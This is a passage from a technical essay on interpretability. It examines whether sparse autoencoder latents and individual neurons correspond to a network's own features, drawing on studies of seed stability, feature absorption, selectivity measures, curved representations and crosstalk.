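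The larger SAEs therefore found more information, but some of their latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that latents were combining as well as splitting. Leask and colleagues explain how latents combine using Smith's example of three colors and three shapes. If a dictionary has six latents, one per color and one per shape, a blue square activates two of them. If it has nine latents, one per combination, the blue square activates only one.

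The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement, as it did for the "red triangle" latent, because the total activation falls from 2 to √2. If the SAE instead limits the number of active latents, using one latent per object leaves room for another to reconstruct something else. The incentive grows with the number of properties. With three sizes added, the parts require nine latents and give a total activation of 3, while the combinations require 27 latents and give √3. If there are too few latents for all the combinations, using latents for the parts is better because they can still reconstruct every object.

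So the dictionary can go from six latents to nine while the network stays the same. In Thorpe's terms, the six latents form a semi-local code and the nine form a local one. A researcher who trained only the larger SAE could wrongly conclude that the layer has a dedicated direction for every object, when it represents objects as combinations of color and shape.

Stability across seeds is also limited evidence that latents are the network's features, because every run uses the same penalty and could produce the same nine combinations. These combinations would look crowded, since the directions for a blue square and a blue circle have a similarity of ½, while the directions for the six parts are perpendicular. Crowding might therefore predict stability even if the latents are not the network's features.

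The relations among the nine directions give a clue that each one combines a color and a shape. The direction for a blue circle minus the direction for a blue square equals the direction for a red circle minus the direction for a red square. Because of such relations, the nine directions span only five dimensions. A second SAE trained on the directions could therefore break them down into colors and shapes.

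Leask and colleagues trained such a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, where chance was 20%. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's latents with the most similar ones from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder, it worked about as well.

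This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its parts depend on the same kinds of choices. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the canonical units, and they are unsure whether any exist.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

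Another way to separate the network's contribution from the method's is to remove what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after randomizing the models' weights in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic interpretability as SAEs for trained models.

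That result makes sense because a random network, though it has learned nothing, still turns different tokens into different vectors. If a latent responds to the vectors for one word, a description such as "the word *river*" will predict its activity very well, but this interpretability comes from the text. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with such random baselines and measuring how abstract a latent is, since high average scores can't show that an SAE found features the model computes.

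Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the SAEs could still get high interpretability scores, but the stable share fell sharply. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares dictionaries trained with the same recipe and data on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialized copy. It measures leverage, which reflects how much each direction contributes to spanning the space. In all ten layers tested, leverage was more uneven in the trained model's dictionaries, while the unevenness in the random copy's dictionaries was close to the theoretical minimum. SAE training alone therefore doesn't produce the greater unevenness, though the evidence comes from one pair of models.

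A second type of control keeps the trained network but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of restricted SAE on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, the second kept the encoder weights fixed at theirs, and the third let the decoder directions move only while their similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above.

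| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps seriously weaken such scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. But the gaps don't show that the learned directions are arbitrary, because an encoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent when the decoder is frozen. The third restriction, a similarity of at least 0.8, still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. A frozen encoder's directions can't turn at all, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that the images furthest along a random direction look coherent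 to people.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a more favorable comparison. It uses latents to match corresponding entries in different collections, such as biomedical vocabularies, and its control is a random encoder with the same number of outputs (131,072). Both codes were sparse and gave more weight to rare latents. The score averages the reciprocal of the correct entry's rank, so first place counts 1 and second place ½. On the biomedical tasks, the learned dictionary beat the random one by 0.10 to 0.13, and the random one did worse than the network's original activations. The learned latents therefore carry useful information beyond what sparsity and rarity provide. Some of that information may still come from the SAE's training data, which doesn't affect a random encoder.

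### Each design assumes an arrangement

Artificial data let researchers check an SAE's latents against the true features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered only 3 features with a similarity above 0.8.

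In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference didn't show up in reconstruction. Whether latents reappear is also a separate question from whether they are correct. On GPT-2, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had almost identical shares of stable and unstable latents, despite their different recovery rates in this test.

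*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why designs differ. The encoder determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a layer represents small, medium and large by the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A boundary at 2.5 isolates large, but no single boundary isolates medium, because it lies between the other two.

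In a TopK SAE, only the k largest latents stay active, which allows the region of inputs that activates each latent to be more flexible. Hindupur and colleagues argue that this design works when the angles between concepts separate them. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it also assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. If truth takes one dimension and the days of the week take two, no value of k suits both.

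They tested these predictions on artificial data and real activations, and found that SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They also designed an SAE, SpaDE, that allows for concepts of different dimensions and curved boundaries, and reported that it found concepts the others had missed. They concluded that no design is best for every network. An SAE designed for a particular arrangement of concepts may find that arrangement because of its design, so researchers need independent evidence about how the network arranges its concepts.

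### Broad units can be more precise

Colors, shapes and words come in separate kinds, but a position, a temperature or a date can vary continuously, and it isn't clear how many dedicated units such a quantity should have. Hinton and colleagues discussed this problem in 1986 and found, surprisingly, that broadly tuned units can locate something more precisely than narrowly tuned ones. They called this use of broad tuning coarse coding.

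Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot in a square. In a local code, each unit covers its own small cell. In a coarse code, each unit covers a large circular zone, and the zones overlap, so the combination of active units gives the dot's position. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how many times the code changes as the dot moves along a straight line.

If 1,000 units encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1, a local code divides the square into a grid of about 32 by 32 cells, so a dot moving straight across passes through about 32 codes. In the coarse code, each unit has a zone with a radius of 0.1 and a randomly placed center. The dot passes through every zone whose center is within 0.1 of its path. These centers lie in a strip with an area of 0.2, so there are about 200 of them. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone,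 which happens about 400 times. Doubling the radius doubles this number to about 800.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. With n units and zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the number of zones along the path is proportional to n and to the cross-section of the strip, so

accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1).

The accuracy of a local code grows only as the kth root of n, where n is the number of units and k is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, a local code with a million units distinguishes only ten values in each dimension, as in Feldman's example of visual properties, and doubling that accuracy would take 64 million units. Doubling the radius of the zones in a six-dimensional coarse code makes it 32 times as accurate.

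Large zones help because each unit is active more often and so carries more information. But if several dots fall within the same large zone, the active units no longer show where each one is. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues suggested that zones should be about as wide as the distance between things present at the same time. Coarse coding also suits only tasks in which nearby positions should have similar effects, because nearby positions activate nearly the same units.

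SAE training, by contrast, penalizes active latents, which discourages broad, overlapping zones even where they would describe a quantity more efficiently.

### Curved features

Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which makes sense because Sunday is next to Monday. A circle needs only two dimensions, but it isn't a single direction, and a dictionary can cover it in several ways.

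Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly with at most two latents active. But a point halfway between two of the directions requires an activation of 1 from each, for a total of 2. With seven latents, one for each day, the total is always 1. As with the colored shapes, the sparsity penalty favors replacing a few general latents with many specific ones.

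A quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day, has no natural number of latents. If 12 latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and only one is active at a time, the largest reconstruction error is sin 15°, or about 0.26. With 120 latents, it is about 0.03. The number of latents depends on how much error the researcher will accept. The starting position is also arbitrary, because rotating all the latents by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Different seeds can therefore divide the same circle in different places.

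*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests what SAEs do with such shapes, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days, colors, ages and temperatures formed smooth curves or surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. The researchers then moved the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the model uses these shapes when it answers.

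The researchers trained five SAE designs and distinguished three outcomes. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own section. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, and no small group accounts for the curve. They mostly found dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the curves occupied.

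Most SAEs represented years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade. This can cover a century with about 20 latents instead of 100. It resembles the simplest code that Hinton and colleagues considered for a dot, with one group of units for its horizontal position and another for its vertical position. It also shares that code's weakness, because if 1945 and 1962 are both present, the active latents fit 1942 and 1965 equally well.

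The paper compares these latents to neurons whose overlapping responses jointly encode a position. The comparison fits the SAE better than the network. Hinton and colleagues' broadly tuned units were part of the system that used them. Here, the network may represent the day with two coordinates in a plane, and the overlapping latents may exist only because the SAE must reconstruct a curve from straight directions.

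Researchers can sometimes identify which latents cover the same curve. These latents need not point in similar directions, so the paper groups latents by how they affect one another's chances of being active. Latents that jointly span a curve tend to be active together, while those that cover separate sections tend to exclude one another. The method recovered known groups for temperature, color and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers consider it a workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups unreliable.

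### Useful descriptions and stable subspaces

Several of these researchers conclude that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose describe it as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. In the matching experiments, for example, both entries pass through the same SAE, so their codes are comparable even if a different seed would have changed both codes.

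Uniqueness can also matter less when researchers need stable latents and don't mind how they get them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

This is a good defense of SAEs as tools, but it gives up the localist claim. A localist says that the network has a unit for each thing, not just that it is useful to describe it that way.

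A stronger reply is that the network does have definite parts, but they are larger than single directions. Each is a subspace spanned by several directions, such as the plane that contains the days of the week. Two dictionaries can cover the same plane with different latents. For example, if three latents are spaced 120 degrees apart and we rotate them all by 60 degrees, they still cover the plane, but each has a similarity of only ½ to the nearest original latents. The test for matching latents would count the originals as missing.

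Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in training. They made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they covered were more alike across seeds than chance would predict. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, too, the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents fitted those of other runs almost as well.

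But the real subspace was much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions and the stable ones about 80%. Even a random subspace of the smaller size would contain, on average, 60% of a direction's squared length. The finding about neighbor crowding also fits poorly with the artificial example, where the 20 features crowded into a plane are the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

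Where the reply does hold, it supports a position closer to the 1986 view than to localism. If the days of the week have their own plane, the network has a dedicated place for days, but each day is a pattern across the plane's dimensions. Hinton and colleagues had proposed representations that were "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for different kinds of things and overlapping patterns inside each module.

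## What does selectivity show about a neuron or a dictionary feature?

To work out what a neuron or an SAE latent stands for, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it. Its selectivity is how exclusively it responds to one kind of thing. Researchers measure selectivity in several ways, and the same neuron can look like a nearly perfect butterfly detector by one measure and a very poor one by another.

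People also use selectivity to support claims that need different evidence. Suppose a unit tends to be more active when a picture contains a toaster. The unit carries information about toasters, because its activity helps us guess whether one is present. But it may not stand for toasters, since it might respond to shiny metal. The network also may not use the unit to recognize toasters, because later layers might ignore it or use it to recognize kitchens. Recording the unit's activity can show what information it carries and, if the inputs are varied enough, what it responds to. To learn how the network uses the unit, we have to change something in the network, such as the unit's activity, and observe the effect.

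### One unit, two thresholds

Suppose we show a network 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 contain toasters, and treat every image that activates a unit above some threshold as a detection. Three measures describe the result:

precision = toasters above the threshold / all images above the threshold

hit rate = toasters above the threshold / all toasters

false-alarm rate = other images above the threshold / all other images

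The 100 images that activate the unit most strongly all contain toasters. If we lower the threshold until 800 toaster images activate the unit above it, 3,200 other images do too.

| Images above the threshold | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 80% | 0.32% |

Anyone who used this to find toasters would either miss 90% of them or get four wrong images for every right one, even though someone who looked only at the top 100 images would call it a toaster detector. The false-alarm rate stays low even at the second threshold because it is measured as a share of the non-toaster images. There are 999 of those for every toaster, so a tiny fraction of them outnumbers the toasters.

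Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.10 at the first threshold and about 0.80 at the second. It does not depend on how rare toasters are, so a unit can have high informedness and low precision.

Class-conditional mean selectivity doesn't use a threshold. It compares the unit's average activation for the class, μ_A, with its average for everything else, μ_B:

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B).

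If the unit averages 9 for toasters and 1 for other images, the score is 0.8. But a score based on averages can be misleadingly high or low. A unit that responds to a single toaster and nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, even though it misses the other 999. A unit that gives 11 for every toaster and 10 for every other image scores only 0.05, although it separates them perfectly.

The most demanding measure is strict localist selectivity, which requires every member of the class to activate the unit more strongly than any non-member. The toaster unit fails because 3,200 non-toaster images activate it more strongly than 200 of the toaster images do.

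### Butterfly units that miss butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Bowers, compared these measures on real image classifiers in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. Other studies had used class-conditional mean selectivity, which made the conclusions hard to compare.

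The main test used AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Gale and colleagues recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. None of the recorded units met the strict localist criterion, though Bowers and colleagues had found units that did in small recurrent networks.

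One unit was highly selective for Monarch butterflies but had a low hit rate. Monarchs appeared in 59 of its top 60 images, and its mean selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and another 72 butterflies didn't activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold to maximize informedness, which reached 0.82, caught most of the Monarch butterflies, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. They confusingly call this percentage a false-alarm rate, though it is the complement of precision. By the definition given above and in their own methods section, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 18% when informedness is 0.82. Other images outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate put many more other images than Monarchs above the threshold.

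The low precision is partly due to the choice of threshold. Maximizing informedness favors a lenient threshold when the class is rare, and a stricter one would admit fewer errors. A fairer test measures the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than any image outside the class. The highest score was 8%, from another unit that responded to Monarchs. A single odd image could lower this score a lot, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be errors.

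Mean selectivity also gave some strange results. For the hidden unit with the highest score, 0.94, only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to the relevant class. Another unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly.

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, a technique that generates images to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers looked at panels of 100 such images and said whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. For the output units, which are trained to represent particular categories, 71% of the answers were yes. For the two hidden layers tested, the figure was about 21%, and at least 80% of volunteers said yes for fewer than 5% of the units. Even when people agreed on what a hidden unit's images showed, their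 answer usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

The researchers then examined units in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. Their test set of 100,000 images included 300 of buses. One VGG-16 unit had an average activation of 132 for buses and 16 for other images, so it clearly carried information about buses. But only 45% of its top 100 images were buses, and none of the supposed bus detectors reached 60%. Among the GoogLeNet units trained to classify objects, the one with the best Network Dissection score had no buses in its top 100.

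These tests measure slightly different things. Network Dissection checks whether a unit is active in the part of an image where people have outlined a bus. The photographs Gale and colleagues used have only one label each, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene may count as a false alarm. Some of the bus units may therefore be more selective for buses than they appeared in that test.

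A unit can also fail as a butterfly detector because "butterfly" is the wrong description of what it detects. Gale and colleagues think the Monarch unit responds to some unknown property that is more common in Monarchs than in other images. If that property were, say, a pattern of orange and black, the unit might detect it very well. Low selectivity for the 1,000 categories in the training data is good evidence that the hidden units tested don't stand for those categories, but it doesn't rule out selectivity for something else.

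Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The toaster unit fails this standard at its lower threshold because it has 800 hits and 200 misses but 3,200 false alarms.

### The same measures applied to latents

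Bricken and colleagues asked similar questions about the latents in their dictionary for a one-layer language model. They used "specificity" to mean how often a context is present when the latent is active, or precision, and "sensitivity" to mean how often the latent is active when the context is present, or the hit rate.

To measure these, they needed a way to identify each context without using the latent. They chose contexts with distinctive characters, such as Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. For a string s, they estimated

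log(P(s | context) / P(s)),

which is positive if the string is more likely in that context than in the training text as a whole.

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the main Arabic latent. This share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Monarch butterflies were about as rare among the AlexNet images (0.17%). No AlexNet unit had a precision above 4% at the threshold with the highest informedness.

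The latent is much more specific, but the comparison favors it. A model can identify Arabic script from a token's characters, while recognizing a Monarch takes many steps of processing. The AlexNet threshold was chosen to balance hits against false alarms, whereas the latent's threshold was zero. Bricken and colleagues also chose latents for contexts that were easy to define, so the results don't show how specific a typical latent is.

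The correlation between a latent's activity and the score for its context measures how well the latent tracks that context overall. For the Arabic latent, the correlation was 0.74. If both quantities were either on or off, the correlation for such a rare context would be roughly the square root of the product of precision and hit rate. A precision of 81% and a hit rate of 68% would then give 0.74. This is only a guide, because the latent's activation isn't just on or off, but it shows that a latent can have a fairly high correlation with its context and still miss many instances of it.

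The correlations for the other latents were 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Some of the disagreement came from the scores rather than the latents. The base64 score was also high for hexadecimal strings, which had their own latent. The DNA score rejected sequences containing spaces, so the DNA latent's correct responses to them counted as false alarms.

Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because they mainly wanted to rule out polysemanticity. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if we examine only the examples that activate them most strongly. One of the researchers therefore scored examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, without knowing whether they came from latents or neurons. A score above 8 meant the interpretation fitted quite well. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, across 412 sets of examples from 162 latents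 and neurons.

The interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. In a one-layer model, this matters less for explaining predictions, because a weak activation has a proportionally small effect on the output. It matters more when someone uses the latent as a detector, since every activation above the threshold then counts equally.

### When a narrower latent takes over

Feature absorption is a systematic cause of low sensitivity. For example, it can stop a latent for women's names from firing on *Lily*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and showed that it arises when one feature always occurs with a more general one, as when the word *short* always begins with S.

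A sparse autoencoder with four latents, trained on artificial data containing four perpendicular features, recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a combination of both features.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labeled examples. They compared each probe with the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. The sparsest SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low hit rates, while the least sparse had the opposite problem.

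One latent seemed to stand for words starting with S. Its F1 score, a common summary of precision and hit rate, was 0.81:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

The main latent's score of 0.81 is well above the toaster unit's scores of 0.18 and 0.32 at its two thresholds. But the main latent did not activate on *short*, even though the model could give the word's first letter. A different latent, which responded to variants of *short*, activated instead. Although its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, it was about five times as active as the main latent usually was, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction.

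Removing the *short* latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers took the probe's direction out of the latent, so the *short* latent was supplying the information about the first letter.

In this case, the network represents and uses the property even though the latent that seems to stand for it is inactive. An inactive latent therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has failed to represent the property.

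To estimate how common absorption was, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if a single other latent, pointing partly in the probe's direction, had a much larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate was the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

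This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is still weakly active. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Adding latents can therefore make a general latent less sensitive, even though the dictionary represents more.

### Coffee, coffins and the strongest examples

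The strongest examples don't show a unit's misses, or whether it responds to a broader or different category that happens to include the same examples. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several cases of the second problem in publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where a language model had written the latents' descriptions from texts that activated them.

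A latent described as "references to coffee" also responded to *coffin*. The model splits both words into tokens, the first of which is *coff*, and the latent seemed to respond to that token. The researchers then had the model complete a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when they suppressed the latent, it avoided that word and used others, such as *casket*. This effect fitted the token rather than the description. Another latent, supposedly for Morocco, also responded to parts of *morsel* and *morals*.

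A handful of examples can easily miss some of what activates a latent. Suppose *coffee* occurs 20 times as often as *coffin* and both activate the latent equally. Ten randomly chosen activating examples would include no *coffin* about 61% of the time, and the latent would then look perfectly selective for *coffee*.

Other descriptions were wrong about context. A latent described as referring to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was active after phrases like "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word *coffee* alone. A latent described as being about climate change was active on over 96% of tokens, so we can infer almost nothing from its activity about whether a text concerns the climate, even if its strongest examples share that topic.

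Ronge and colleagues also tested five latents from the same layer whose descriptions all mentioned coffee. They chose ten terms to suit each description, such as *WiFi* for café culture. If the descriptions captured the differences between the latents, each latent should have been the most active of the five on the terms chosen for it. Only two were.

The researchers also found latents that behaved as described, including a different coffee latent that responded in English, German and Japanese. Their study shows that a good description of a latent's strongest examples can be a poor description of the latent. It doesn't measure how often descriptions are wrong, because the researchers were looking for failures and present individual examples.

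Automatic scoring can have the same blind spot. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tests SAEs for image models using the ten images that most strongly activate a latent. A language model is given captions for parts of five of these images, along with the latent's activations, and guesses what concept they share. It then uses this guess to predict the activations for the other five images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

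A sparse latent is inactive for most random images, so the test mainly compares very strong activations with none. Bricken and colleagues had made the same criticism of an earlier version of the test, which was used on text. A description can score well on the test without being right about weaker activations or explaining which members of a class the latent misses.

The results in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also give little reason to trust any one score. Across 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset, the automatic score didn't correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including one based on the similarity of the images that activate a latent. In a survey about two latents, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87. None of the measures is a hit rate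 or a false-alarm rate, and several assess the dictionary as a whole.

### Removing selective units

A network might not use a unit, even a perfectly selective one. One way to check is to delete the unit, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They found that units with high class-conditional mean selectivity weren't especially important to the networks' performance. According to Gale and colleagues, they also warned that methods based on analyzing highly selective units might be misleading.

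Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation* that overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. Removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the classes they were selective for more than recognition of other classes. For example, if a network recognizes 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on toasters from 80% to 30% without affecting the other classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

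The two findings are therefore compatible. The second is evidence that the network uses selective units for something related to their classes. But it doesn't establish that a unit stands for its class, because removing a unit that responds to shiny metal would also harm recognition of toasters more than recognition of dogs. Deletion can also make a unit look less important than it is if other units carry the same information. Page's definition of localism explicitly allowed for this redundancy.

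In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that encouraged or discouraged class selectivity in hidden units, rather than deleting selective units from a trained network. Networks whose units were less selective could be just as accurate, and sometimes more so, while encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy.

This is strong evidence that these networks don't need highly class-selective hidden units to classify images. A less selective network still needs information about classes, so it must carry that information in patterns over several units. But an ordinary network may still use its selective units, even if a network can learn to do without them. The experiments also concerned only selectivity for the classes in the task, and hidden units could be selective for parts or textures instead.

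### Latents against simple baselines

Researchers have compared SAE latents with methods that don't use an SAE. If a latent represents a concept and the network uses it that way, the latent should be good for detecting the concept and for steering, which means changing activations to make the model write about it.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two sizes of Gemma 2. Its concepts came from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers across the two models. A language model wrote responses that included each concept. For the detection test, it also wrote responses that used a related word in a different sense, which can expose a mistaken description.

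One of the simplest baselines, difference-in-means, needs only a set of labeled examples. It averages the activation vectors from text with the concept and subtracts the average from text without it:

w = mean with concept − mean without concept.

Projecting the activations onto w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to them steers the model toward it. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

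For steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scored 2, 2 and 1 got 1.5, but one that scored 2, 2 and 0 got 0. This penalizes a method that makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge without answering the question.

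Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, which retrains the model on examples. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

The baselines had an advantage because they learned from labeled examples of each concept, while the SAEs learned their latents without labels. This advantage affects what the result shows about latents, though it doesn't matter to someone choosing a tool. A latent could be excellent at detecting or producing something and still do badly because its description was wrong. The *coff* latent would fail as a coffee detector for this reason.

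Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer evidence in *Steering LLMs?* that the problem lay partly in how latents were chosen and described. When they selected and labeled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, on the same steering benchmark. The dictionaries therefore seem to contain better directions for steering than the original test found. But this result depended on supervision, so it doesn't support trusting an automatic description without checking it.

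In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for probing, training some probes on SAE latents and others on the model's ordinary activations. An SAE computes its latents from those activations, so it can't add information about the input, but it could make a concept easier to find. A probe that needs only one or two latents should learn from fewer examples and be less affected by labeling errors.

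The researchers therefore tested difficult conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, mislabeled examples and test data that differed from the training data. Latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. This is evidence against the idea that dictionaries generally provide a ready-made unit for any concept we want to detect. It is weaker evidence that the network itself lacks such units, since absorption and splitting could make the dictionary's version of a concept harder to use than the network's own.

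Neither kind of comparison directly shows how a network normally uses a direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may ignore it. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a change along the direction, but perhaps only at strengths that ordinary text never produces. The response can also change unexpectedly with strength. When Ronge and colleagues moderately amplified a tennis latent, the model's stated favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification made it talk about tennis.

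The experiment with *short* came closer to testing ordinary use. Chanin and colleagues removed a latent's contribution while the model processed a normal word, measured the effect on a task that depended on the word's first letter, and then checked which part of the latent's direction was responsible. The latent that affected the task was the one for *short*, so choosing the latent most selective for the letter S would have picked the wrong one.

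## Which arguments about interference still apply?

In the old debate, "interference" referred to three different problems. Crosstalk is interference between active features. The superposition catastrophe occurs when the patterns for several things are active together and the blend doesn't show which things they were. Catastrophic interference is the overwriting of old learning by new. The first two concern a network's activity, which is all that a dictionary describes, while the third concerns the knowledge in its connections.

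### How many features can be active at once?

The crosstalk between two features may be tiny, but the contributions of many active features add up.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its features have random directions of length 1. The overlap between two directions is then typically about 0.03, positive or negative. If k features are active with value 1, their combined crosstalk in the readout of an inactive feature is typically about √(k/1000). With 10 active features, this is 0.1, and an inactive feature almost never passes a threshold of ½. With 100 active features, it is 0.32, and about 6% of the inactive features pass. If the layer stores 10,000 features, that is more than 500 false detections, compared with 100 active features.

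Training can reduce these errors by giving perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. This offers little protection against inputs chosen to cause errors.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps with each of 1,000 others by 0.03, positively for some and negatively for the rest. If an attacker changes each of those features by 0.02, always with the sign that raises the first feature's readout, the readout rises by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.6, which is enough to pass the threshold. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the readout by about 0.02.

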